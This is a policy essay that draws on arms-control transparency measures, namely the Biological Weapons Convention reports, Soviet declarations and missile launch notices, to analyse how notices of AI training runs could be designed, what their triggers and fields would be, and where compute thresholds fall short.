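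The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 parties but no inspectorate. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year. Experts drew up the forms in 1987, and the parties expanded them in 1991 and revised them in 2011, according to a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025). The unit, a small secretariat that the parties fund, collects the reports, which are due on 15 April and cover laboratories and biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, publication of research, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

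As with the Code, participation started slowly and later rose. By 1991 nearly 40 of the convention's more than 100 parties had filed. In 2024 a record 113 did, about 60 per cent of the membership, and by 12 September 2025, 108 had already filed for the following round. *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), from the United Nations, records an August 2025 briefing by Daniel Feakes, who heads the unit. He told delegates that the number of parties that had never filed a report had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35, and that the number meeting the April deadline had risen from 39 to 67. His unit had held 55 training events in about three years, with 1,888 participants. Some of the officials who prepare the reports told the unit that they had no legal power to demand information from other ministries, which suggests that some reports are incomplete without any intent to deceive.

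More reports do not necessarily mean that more people read them. In late 2024 the unit surveyed about 60 of the national officials who handle the reports. Only 7 per cent said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 30 per cent hardly ever did and 29 per cent never did. The public could not read about 65 per cent of the reports filed by August 2025, because they were restricted to other governments. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues count this lack of analysis among the system's main weaknesses, along with low participation, restricted access and doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate. The survey sample was small and not necessarily representative, but even a rough result is a warning for AI, because a developer has little reason to take care over a report that nobody will compare with last year's.

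Feakes told the delegates that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". He was using "declaration" in the stricter sense of arms control treaties, a statement that inspectors can check. Delegates accepted that the reports can promote compliance but cannot be used to assess it, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), a daily record by the observer Richard Guthrie. They disagreed about whether states have any obligation to file, and several wanted to make the reports mandatory. Delegates also worried that longer forms would bring in fewer reports. Bhutan's delegate argued that small states lack staff, not political will. A year later, negotiators provisionally agreed on a text about the reports, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The text depends on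 a wider package that they were to settle at a last session in December 2026.

### The Soviet declarations

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and was secretly violating it when the yearly reports began. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and under Biopreparat, an organisation that passed as civilian. Seven or eight were stand-by factories that together could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

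Outsiders had suspicions long before there were any reports. According to the Soviet doctors in charge, anthrax killed 64 people in Sverdlovsk in April 1979. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but the US government suspected a leak from a military laboratory, which later investigation confirmed. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts that by 1984 the United States was formally accusing the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive programme.

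The Soviet reports, as summarised in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991), still looked generous. The original forms covered every research centre with a maximum-containment laboratory, which is sealed for work on the most dangerous germs, and biological defence centres with laboratories one level below. The Soviet Union declared eight non-military centres of the first kind and four military centres of the second. It also listed a military establishment in Sverdlovsk, which it said had no containment facilities and so did not have to be declared, and gave references to papers by military microbiologists. The United States declared six sites in all.

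The forms of the time covered laboratories, not factories, so the gap between thirteen declared sites and a programme of 40 to 50 is not a fair measure of the deception. Besides leaving sites out, the Soviet Union misled other countries about the work at sites whose locations it had declared. In February 1991 President Bush told Congress that the United States welcomed the Soviet data but believed that illegal work was continuing at facilities it had long suspected, and that "not all of these facilities" appeared in the declaration. Evidently some of them did. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, quoted the passage in the UNIDIR Newsletter (1991). An AI developer could similarly declare a training run's true size but describe its purpose falsely.

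In July 1988 the United States asked the Soviet government for more information about the anthrax outbreak and the location of the Sverdlovsk facility, according to a declassified US State Department cable, *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention* (1989). The Soviet government answered in August, corrected the location in December, and asked about American laboratories with military contracts. In May 1989, ten months after the July request, the United States requested further clarification and was still asking what the facility was for. It also proposed that each side list its laboratories' published papers.

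The programme came to light because people who had worked in it talked. In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain, where British and American officials questioned him. In March 1990 the two governments jointly asked Moscow to end the programme, and between May 1990 and July 1991 their leaders, ministers and ambassadors pressed Moscow about it up to fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show he knew of it. In a written reply to the US Secretary of State, headed *Biological weapons*, the Soviet government denied any breach of the convention but offered visits to every facility on an American list, and places there for American scientists.

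Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme. That September Russia agreed to give foreign inspectors access to military sites, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. The Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities opened because American and European aid programmes were paying to convert them to civilian work. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. After Vladimir Putin became president, Russian officials went back to claiming that the programme had been purely defensive, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

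According to Zilinskas, most of what is known about the programme comes from Biopreparat's former scientists and administrators, some of whom defected while others stayed in Russia and spoke later. The officers who ran the military side have never described it honestly. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote a history of the programme together, so their accounts are not independent, but Yeltsin's admission confirms the main point.

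The yearly reports did not uncover the Soviet programme, and there is no sign that the duty to file them restrained it. They may still have been of some use. Meselson argued in 1991 that regular declarations give other states a baseline, so they know what to ask and where to look when suspicious evidence appears. If a defector describes weapons work at a laboratory that his government has declared harmless, foreign officials can raise that specific contradiction. This use depends on the defector, or on other evidence that the declaring government does not control. Every rocket launch provides such evidence for checking missile declarations. In the Soviet case, it took the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk and a defection ten years later.

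Unverified reports also cannot clear a country that has been falsely accused. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons made from fungi, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. American, British and Swedish military laboratories could not confirm the first findings of toxins, and the yellow samples that scientists properly examined under a microscope proved to be bee droppings. The US government was still repeating the charge in 1991. A Soviet report that listed no such poisons could not have refuted it, because a guilty government would have left them out too. A developer or country falsely accused of secretly training a dangerous model would be in the same position.

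## How outside detection supports unverified notice

Outsiders had almost nothing to compare the Soviet biological reports with, but they have plenty of data on missile launches, most of it from sensors that a few governments built to warn of a nuclear attack. Arms control negotiators call a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors its national technical means.

### How other countries see a launch

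A large rocket burns many tonnes of propellant in its first few minutes, and the hot exhaust glows brightly in infrared light. Warning satellites can detect that glow within a minute or so of launch. They provide the launch's time and place, a rough heading and, from the brightness and length of the burn, some idea of the rocket's size. They usually can't track the rocket once its engines stop and the glow ends.

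Radars on the ground can then follow it. A radar sends radio pulses and times the echoes, which gives the missile's position and, after several pulses, its speed and direction. Because a ballistic missile coasts once its engines stop, these are enough to calculate where it came from and roughly where it will land. But a radar cannot see below the horizon, so it cannot detect a rocket 2,000 kilometres away until the rocket has climbed more than 300 kilometres. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) explains how the Russian system combines both kinds of sensor.

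Few countries have a complete system for detecting missile launches. In October 2019 Vladimir Putin said that only Russia and the United States had one and disclosed that Russia was helping China build its own, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Many of the Code's subscribers would learn of an unannounced launch only if a better-equipped government told them.

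The launching state provides some evidence itself when it warns pilots and ships to avoid an area, as governments do under the international conventions on civil aviation and safety at sea. These warnings need not mention a missile, but anyone can plot them on a map. If one closed area is beside a known launch site and another is thousands of kilometres away in a straight line, they most likely lie on the path of a rocket. Commercial satellite photographs can also show vehicles gathering at a launch pad before a launch or scorched ground after it, but a mobile launcher may come and go between two photographs.

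Together these sources can establish when and where a rocket took off and where it went, but they reveal much less about what it carried and why it was launched. A dummy warhead can follow the same path as a real one. Maitre notes that even countries with satellites and radars can find it hard to distinguish between a missile test, a civilian space launch and an incoming attack. A satellite launcher eventually becomes recognizable because it keeps accelerating until it reaches orbit, but officers who fear an attack may have to decide what it is before then.

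Warning systems also report launches that never happened, and launch notices cannot prevent these false alarms. In September 1983 Soviet satellites signalled several missiles rising from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, and investigators later blamed software that had misread the signal in difficult lighting. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) also describes a case from January 1978, when the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East was showing the equipment to a visiting party official. He ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and a simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff as a real alarm. The army command called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that American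 missile crews received warning of a massive Soviet strike on 9 November 1979.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

Notice helps when a launch is real but harmless, as the Norwegian rocket launch of January 1995 should have shown. In a letter dated 21 December 1994, published by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005), Norway's foreign ministry told the foreign embassies in Oslo that three research rockets, including a four-stage Black Brant XII, would fly from Andøya between 15 January and 10 February. They would launch between 5 a.m. and noon, on whatever days suited the scientists. The ministry gave coordinates for the areas where the stages would fall, asked the embassies to inform their authorities, and added that no reply was necessary.

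This notice was good by the Code's later standards. It went out more than three weeks ahead and included impact areas, which the Code does not ask for. The Black Brant took off on 25 January at 7.24 a.m. local time, inside the announced window. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, within view of a Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk on the Kola peninsula. The warning system apparently raised an alarm. That day the Russian news agency Interfax, citing a defence ministry source, reported that Russia had shot the missile down. Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later, since Russia had no missile defences in the area. The report shocked Norwegian officials, according to the University of Oslo's Oslo Nuclear Project, which worked from Norwegian archives.

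Podvig, like Maitre, thinks the letter probably never reached the radar operators. In 2005 the Russian Nuclear Forces Project suggested that the Russian military may instead have taken the letter for another routine announcement, since Andøya had already launched more than 600 rockets, and missed that this rocket was far larger than its predecessors. Norway had named the rocket and its four stages but had not pointed out the difference in size. The announced period was also very loose, covering seven hours a day for 27 days, or 189 hours, for flights that each lasted only minutes.

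If the letter went astray, Russia needed a better way to pass messages from diplomats to radar crews. If it arrived but nobody understood it, Norway needed to describe how the rocket would look on radar. The head of US forces in Europe, General George Joulwan, did know about the launch beforehand and knew that Russia had notice of it, according to the US European Command (EUCOM).

Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects competing accounts of how dangerous the incident was. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase is a terminal for consulting military leaders and authorising a response. Some Russian writers later attributed the alarm to the rocket's path, which resembled that of a missile launched from an American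 submarine. A single such missile, exploding at high altitude, might have blinded Russia's radars before a larger attack.

Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten. He has found no disinterested source confirming that anyone activated the briefcase that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated it to Yeltsin the day after. Even if it had been activated, it would only have let the leadership send a preliminary command that made a later launch order possible. After that command, Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on the country's own territory. Yeltsin also had reason to exaggerate. The newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of Russia's strength because the war in Chechnya was making its army look weak.

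The documents are too sparse to settle the matter, but Podvig's account fits the known procedures better than the dramatic version that Maitre repeats. Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) argues that the same alarm during a political crisis might have led to a Russian launch, which is harder to rule out. Podvig notes that since 2020 Russian doctrine has explicitly mentioned nuclear use in response to reliable data that missiles are on their way, although he doubts that this is the preferred option.

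On either view, the alarm arose because Russia had a radar that could detect the rocket. Most of the thirty or so countries that Norway notified had no such radar and could not have mistaken the launch for an attack. In conference papers from March 2000, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Russian officials praised Norway for announcing its research rockets, because these flew through areas that Russian warning systems watched and could therefore cause misunderstandings. A government has a greater need to explain an activity in advance when its rivals have better sensors to detect it.

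### Why governments did not share their sensors

If detection makes notices more useful and truthful, governments might improve them further by pooling their sensor data. Around 2000, Russia and the United States discussed several ways to do this, but none came into operation.

The broadest plan was the Global Control System that Yeltsin proposed in 1999. At a meeting in Moscow in March 2000, Russian officials described a "transparency regime" for missile and space launches that included advance notice. They also offered rewards, which Rice (2000) lists in *Russia Proposes Global Regime On Missile Proliferation* as security assurances for countries that gave up missiles as a means of delivering weapons of mass destruction, help from the UN Security Council if someone used such weapons against them, and assistance with peaceful space programmes.

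The United States liked the Russian plan's exchange of launch data but objected to most of the rest. According to leaked American documents, it thought that the plan might legitimise the missile programmes of "rogue states", that guaranteeing the security of countries that disarmed was unworkable, that aid for space rockets could easily benefit missiles, and that the existing export-control regime should remain the only forum for such talks. Van Diepen recounts that the two countries' presidents nevertheless agreed in July 2000 to work on a mechanism combining the Russian plan with the proposed code of conduct. The Code kept the launch notices but not the security guarantees.

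More than 70 governments, including China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan, attended a second Moscow conference in February 2001, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States was the only member of the export-control regime that did not attend. Attending a conference commits a government to very little, so the turnout does not show that these four would have joined. But all four have stayed out of the Code, whose members agree to share similar information without a comparable reward.

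The plan for a Joint Data Exchange Center was narrower and gave more practical detail. Alberque and colleagues describe the agreement, which Presidents Clinton and Putin signed in June 2000. Sixteen Americans and nineteen Russians would work together in Moscow around the clock, with 62 Russian support staff, and exchange information on launches that their countries' warning systems had detected. Coverage would begin with the two countries' own long-range missiles and expand in stages to shorter-range missiles and some launches by third countries. For each ballistic missile, the centre would record the time and area of launch, the missile's general class, its direction, and the time and area of impact.

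A companion agreement in December 2000 set up a Pre- and Post-Launch Notification System on paper. Each country would announce a launch between 24 hours and 30 days before its four-day launch window opened, and report again within 48 hours of the launch. Together, the two agreements would have produced an announcement, sensor data from both countries and a later report for many launches. That would have come close to verifying at least the time, place and path of a missile.

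There was a precedent in the temporary centre that American and Russian officers staffed in Colorado Springs around New Year 2000, when both governments worried that computers would misread the new date and issue false warnings. FAS's *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC)* calls that operation successful. The operation dealt with one danger that both sides feared, and everyone knew when it would end.

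The permanent centre never opened. At first the governments argued over whether Americans working on it should pay Russian taxes and who would be liable for damage. The Bush administration, which took office in 2001, gave missile defence a higher priority. *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*, in Arms Control Today, reports that two Russian officials warned in 2007 that Moscow would lose interest if the United States put anti-missile interceptors in Poland. They said Russia did not want to reveal technical details of its warning system to a country building defences nearby. The kindergarten that the two countries had planned to renovate for the centre later went to another use. Talks continued under President Obama and lapsed after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

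Disputes over taxes and liability delayed the centre for several years but probably did not cause its failure. In 2006 the two governments settled the same issues for a more contentious project, and the centre still did not open. The deeper problem was that warning data is sensitive to share and hard for the receiver to trust. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cautioned that sharing it could expose weaknesses in American sensors that Russia might in theory exploit in a surprise attack. Fox News (2015) reports that Geoffrey Forden, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that Russian officers would rely on American information in a crisis. He wanted Washington to help Russia repair its own warning system instead.

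Forden's objection is strong because the centre mattered most in a crisis, when each side would have had most reason to suspect the other's data. An announcement is easier to use, since a country with its own sensors can check it without trusting the sender. Relying on the centre also did harm, because the United States held back its notices under the Code while waiting for it. Governments planning AI notices would be wise not to tie them to a joint monitoring system that may never exist.

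### An illustrative model

A simple model can show why the chance of detection matters so much. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a country or company is about to do something it could announce or keep quiet. Let *p* be the chance that others detect the activity anyway, *L* the loss it suffers if they catch it having stayed silent, and *c* the value of keeping the secret. Giving notice pays if

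p × L > c

If undeclared activity that is detected brings a loss of *L* = 10 and the secret is worth *c* = 2, giving notice is the better choice only if the chance of detection, *p*, exceeds 0.2. For a rocket launch with a 98 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss from silence is 9.8, almost five times the value of the secret. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 1, so silence is the better choice.

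Detection also affects what others can learn from silence. If an observer considers 1,000 cases, activity is under way in 300 of them, and half of the active parties send a truthful notice, then 150 active parties stay silent. With *p* = 0.98, sensors detect 147 of these and miss three. The observer therefore receives no notice and detects nothing in 703 cases, made up of 700 with no activity and the three that the sensors missed. The chance of hidden activity in any one of these cases is 3 ÷ 703, or about 0.4 per cent.

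With *p* = 0.2, sensors catch only 30 of the 150 and miss 120. The chance of hidden activity is then 120 ÷ 820, or about 15 per cent. In general, if *a* is the share of cases with activity and *n* the share of active parties that give notice,

chance of hidden activity = a(1 − n)(1 − p) ÷ [a(1 − n)(1 − p) + (1 − a)]

| Chance of detection (*p*) | Expected loss from silence (*L* = 10) | Does notice pay (*c* = 2)? | Chance of hidden activity behind silence |
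| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | Yes | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 5 | Yes | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2 | Break-even | 15% |
| 0 | 0 | No | 18% |

A sensor that detects one hidden activity in five is therefore only slightly more reassuring than no sensor. The table also makes weak detection look better than it is, because it assumes that half of the active parties give notice at every level of *p*. According to the first formula, fewer should give notice when they are unlikely to be caught. If only a tenth did so at *p* = 0.2, the chance that a silent party is hiding activity would be 24 per cent, not far below the observer's initial 30 per cent.

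Weak evidence can undermine a notice scheme by missing real activity, and also by producing false alarms that discredit correct accusations. Suppose half of the active parties give notice, *p* is 0.2, and the sensors also falsely detect activity in 5 per cent of the 700 innocent cases. The result would be 30 correct accusations and 35 wrong ones. A guilty party could then deny an accusation with a good chance of being believed, so *L* would shrink and parties would have even less reason to give notice.

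The model leaves out the fear that others will mistake a test for an attack. If *A* is the harm such a mistake would cause, counting how unlikely it is, the condition becomes

p × (L + A) > c

Here *p* also multiplies *A*, because nobody can misread a launch they have not detected. With *A* = 10, notice becomes worthwhile at a 10 per cent chance of detection instead of 20 per cent. For a training run, *A* is close to zero.

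Secrecy is also less valuable when others can detect the activity. If a rival will see a missile test anyway, a state that stays silent can hide little more than the date. But an AI developer whose training run goes undetected may keep the whole project secret for months.

The United States went a long time without giving notice of its launches under the Code. This fits the model badly, because other powers could detect the launches. The model can explain it only by assuming that staying silent did the United States very little harm, which is plausible, since it was still notifying Russia separately and its allies did not penalise it. Detection leads a party to give notice only if someone objects to its silence and it cares about the objection.

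Reputation and habit can also lead states to give notice when silence would probably go undetected. Norway and Japan have probably sent their notices without calculating the odds of getting caught, because they want other countries to regard them as reliable or because an office routinely fills in a form before each launch. AI developers could acquire the same habit, especially if notices take little work to prepare. The model implies only that such a habit will be weaker where silence is unlikely to be detected and the secret is valuable.

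### Predictions for AI

If the Code is a good guide, a voluntary scheme for AI notices should develop in five ways. The first, fourth and fifth predictions generalise from the Code's history, and the second and third also follow from the model.

1. Many members will have little to declare. Small firms and countries without large computing centres will join readily, because joining costs them nothing and makes them look responsible. This prediction would fail if the leading developers joined early and smaller organisations saw no point in following.

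2. Developers will give notice mainly of things outsiders would learn anyway, above all public releases. They will seldom announce training runs that fail, or models that they intend to use only internally. This is the best test of whether detection matters, since the other predictions could come true for unrelated reasons. It would fail if developers routinely announced runs that nobody outside could have noticed.

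3. The notices will be thin. A developer will give a model's name, an approximate date and a general purpose, but leave out the training compute, the methods and any dangerous abilities it expects. If outsiders could use the notices to estimate the size of most runs to within a factor of three, say, the prediction would be wrong.

4. Some members will suspend their notices when a rival does not reciprocate, as Russia did in 2008. They may call this a pause, or ask for looser rules that apply to everyone. The prediction would fail if a leading developer stopped sending notices and its competitors carried on for several years.

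5. At least one major rival will stay out. Given the missile record, China is the likeliest to do so if the United States and its allies write the rules, though an American company could also refuse. The absent party may still send occasional notices, as China did before its Pacific missile tests. The prediction would fail if all the leading American and Chinese developers joined on the same terms and kept sending notices.

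## What a training-run notice would say and when it would fall due

Diplomats negotiating the Code could take for granted what a launch is and when it happens. Officials designing a notice for AI training runs would have to decide what it contains, who sends and reads it, and what event or threshold makes it due (the trigger). The four fields in the Code's launch notices would suit training runs fairly well, but training has no equivalent of lift-off to serve as the trigger.

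### The four fields

The table translates the Code's fields, with sample entries for an imaginary company.

| Field in the Code | AI counterpart | Sample entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class of vehicle | Type of model and expected training compute | General-purpose language model, 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Launch window | Start and end of the main run | March to June 2027 |
| Launch area | Developer, operator of the computers, and site | Company X, on rented chips in Texas |
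| Direction | Intended use and route to release | Internal use from July, paid access from October, parameters not published |

The class of vehicle is the item in a launch notice that carries over best to training runs, since a developer can state a run's approximate size in advance. A rival could infer from the total compute roughly how much the developer was spending, but not the model's design. A total of 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, fits both a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens and one with 800 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion. A developer could partly hide its spending by giving a band, such as 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and officials would still know whether to expect one of the largest models. The parameter count, training data and methods are more valuable secrets, and officials who only want a warning do not need them.

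The dates in a launch notice carry over only partly to training runs. A launch is a single event, but a training run can stop for a hardware failure, resume from a saved copy, or continue past its planned end because the model is still improving. End dates are therefore less reliable than start dates. They are also more sensitive, since a competitor that knows when a run will finish can guess the release date and release its own model sooner. Dates to the nearest month, corrected if they slip, would be enough for a government that needs to have testers ready.

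The launch area helps a radar operator match a signal to a notice. A data-centre site is less useful for matching a training run to its notice, because one site can house several runs and one run can span several sites. A developer may also rent its chips, so the form has to name both the developer and the company that operates the computers. Those names are rarely secret, but publishing the exact site with the dates could help someone steal the finished parameters or sabotage the run, so the site belongs in a confidential copy of the notice.

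Direction is the hardest part of a launch notice to adapt to training runs, where its counterpart is intended use. Radar can confirm a rocket's heading within minutes, but an intended use is only a plan, and the developer may not know what the model will be able to do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often discover an AI system's capabilities only after training, or even after release. It would be better to ask how the developer plans to release the model, because the company decides this and outsiders can later compare the answer with what happened. The form could also cover any plans for specialised training in biology or hacking.

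Many AI training runs start from an existing model, so the notice needs an entry that a launch notice does not, giving that model's name and the compute already used to train it. Developers could then report later rounds of post-training as updates under the original reference number.

Training-run notices need a stricter rule on trade secrets than the Code's exemption for commercial confidentiality. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, offers a model. It would let developers redact trade secrets from the reports they publish, but they would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for at least five years and send the Department of Commerce a complete copy.

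### Who sends it and who reads it

Private companies do most frontier training, and a government with no reporting rule of its own may not know about a training run. The developer has the facts first, so it's the natural party to send the first notice. But governments have little power over companies abroad, and a company can drop a voluntary promise when its management or finances change.

A state that hosts training runs could exchange notices with another state, as the United States and Russia do for missile launches. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have each state report every run above a certain size to a central body before the run begins. States would first have to require their companies to tell them about these runs. Governments would be tempted to leave out military and intelligence projects,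 and they could disagree about who should report when an American company trains a model on a local firm's computers in the Gulf. If both states reported, there would be some duplicate notices, but other governments could compare them.

Cloud companies that rent out chips could report as well. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites proposals for them to serve as record-keepers and verifiers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the American executive order of 2023 imposed reporting requirements on cloud providers hosting clusters that could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast internal networks. Providers' reports would be some check on their customers' reports, but not on those of developers that train in their own data centres.

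Of the possible recipients, a national institute with technical staff could make the most use of a notice. According to the accounting firm EY, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made voluntary agreements with several leading developers in May 2026 for access to their models before release. An office like this can prepare tests and ask follow-up questions, and companies may trust it with details they would never publish. But a notice to an American office reassures only the American government.

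Other states would learn the most from notices about a rival's training, but developers and their governments trust those states least. Publishing the notices would let anyone count them and ask about gaps, but it would also inform competitors. A sensible compromise is to send different versions under one reference number. The public would see the developer's name, the compute band and the starting month. Foreign governments would also get the planned route to release and a contact, and the national institute would get the full form.

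### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion active parameters. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, and the active parameters are the ones that a token passes through. The rule of thumb for training compute counts only these. With 30 trillion tokens of training data, the main run takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is well above 10²⁵, the threshold in European law, but below 10²⁶, which American laws use. The developer then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for post-training, bringing the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶. The model crosses the American threshold shortly before post-training ends, without any obvious change in the training run. The chips and the building are the same, and the model is much the same as it was the day before.

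How quickly this happens depends on the cluster. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and that run at 40 per cent of capacity. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, so 10²⁵ FLOP takes

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

and 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days. The next table shows when various triggers would take effect. It assumes that post-training follows immediately at the same speed, that staff start using the model on day 30, and that the company releases it on day 120. In practice post-training often takes longer, because it uses the chips less efficiently and developers stop to test the results.

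| Trigger | When it takes effect |
| --- | --- |
| Developer adopts a plan that exceeds the threshold | Before day 0 |
| Compute used so far passes 10²⁵ FLOP | Day 3 |
| Main run ends | Day 21 |
| Compute used so far passes 10²⁶ FLOP | Day 29 |
| First internal use | Day 30 |
| Thirty days before release | Day 90 |
| Release | Day 120 |

A trigger based on compute already used gives little warning. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the duty to notify would arise one day before staff began using the model. A grace period would delay the notice further. If the developer had two weeks to report after passing 10²⁵ FLOP, the notice could arrive on day 17, when four-fifths of the main run was finished.

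A trigger based on the planned total avoids this delay, but it can miss runs whose plans change. If the developer had intended to spend only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on post-training, it would have expected a total of 9.2 × 10²⁵ and had no reason to send a notice under a 10²⁶ rule. If the results then led it to continue, it would pass the threshold without having planned to. Requiring notice whenever a plan reached half the threshold would cover this run from the start.

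### How developers can stay below a threshold

Repeated post-training weakens a threshold even if nobody intends to evade it. Suppose the developer stops after the main run and then adds 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of post-training every month. If each round counts separately, none comes near 10²⁶ FLOP. If the rounds are added to the main run, the sixth pushes the total over the threshold, though it is no more important than the fifth, and the total stays over with every later round.

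Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers already update their models almost weekly, so a duty to announce every change above the threshold could produce fifty notices a year for one model. A rule could limit the number by requiring a new notice only when total compute has grown by half since the last one. At the rate in the example, a model that had just passed 10²⁶ FLOP would need its next notice ten months later.

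Distillation trains a small model on a large model's answers. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of training material. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP. A 50-billion-parameter model then trains on 10 trillion tokens, including this material, which takes another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under even the European threshold, although the small model may have gained much of the large one's ability. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million.

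Developers can also use computation when the model is running, by having it reason at length before it answers or attempt a problem thousands of times and keep the best result. None of this adds to training compute. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answered in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. This gap is hard to close with a better definition of training, because the developer may not have done any extra training.

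The models a fixed threshold covers also change over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, or sixteenfold growth in two years, so a fixed threshold will soon catch many ordinary models. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute. Ball puts algorithmic efficiency gains at about 400 per cent a year, so an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today might take 2 × 10²⁵ a year from now. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review its threshold at least every two years and would let them raise it but not lower it. They could keep the number of companies covered small, but they could not lower the threshold to cover dangerous models that take less compute to train.

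Ball concludes that regulators should cover companies, including all their models and practices, because "the model" is too unstable to regulate. He adds that many thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to post-training. Belfield defends compute as a measure because officials can know it before training, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want governments to be able to replace the measure itself as well as update the number.

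These positions are easier to combine in a notice scheme than in a licensing law. A company could qualify based on its size and spending, then send notice of each run above a compute threshold. The threshold can be low because sending a short form takes little effort, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Heavy duties, such as outside testing, need a more accurate trigger because mistakes have more serious consequences. Even a low threshold will miss abilities that come mainly from distillation or from computation at the time of use.

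### Release and first internal use

Release is the clearest alternative to a compute threshold. It has a date, and customers can see it, so a company can hardly deny it. A notice a month beforehand would give officials time to test the model. In the example, though, staff would already have been using the model for two months, and a spy could have stolen its parameters. The government would also never hear about a model that the company didn't release.

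First internal use comes earlier and covers such models. It is also much closer to the danger if the model can do AI research or attack computer systems. It is hard to define, though, because engineers try out unfinished versions throughout training. A workable definition might be the first time anyone uses the model for work other than building or testing it, such as writing the company's software. But only the company would know when that happened.

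A notice might also fall due when tests reveal a particular ability. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) includes such reports among its mechanisms for warning about imminent threats. This trigger follows the danger more closely than one based on compute, but it works only if the developer tests for the right ability, and the notice cannot come before training.

These triggers suit different purposes, and a scheme could use several of them. A company would file the first notice when its planned total exceeded the threshold, then update it at first internal use and again at release. One form with two updates per model would be a light burden for a company that spends billions on training, unless it also had to update the form for every small revision.

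### The rules as of December 2026

Governments have already written several reporting rules for frontier models, but few apply before training.

| Rule | Status | Main trigger | Notice before training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP, reached or foreseen | Yes, if the developer foresees it |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, planned or under way | Yes, while it lasted |
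| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Release of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Release of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Planned release | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in Congress | Release of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | No |

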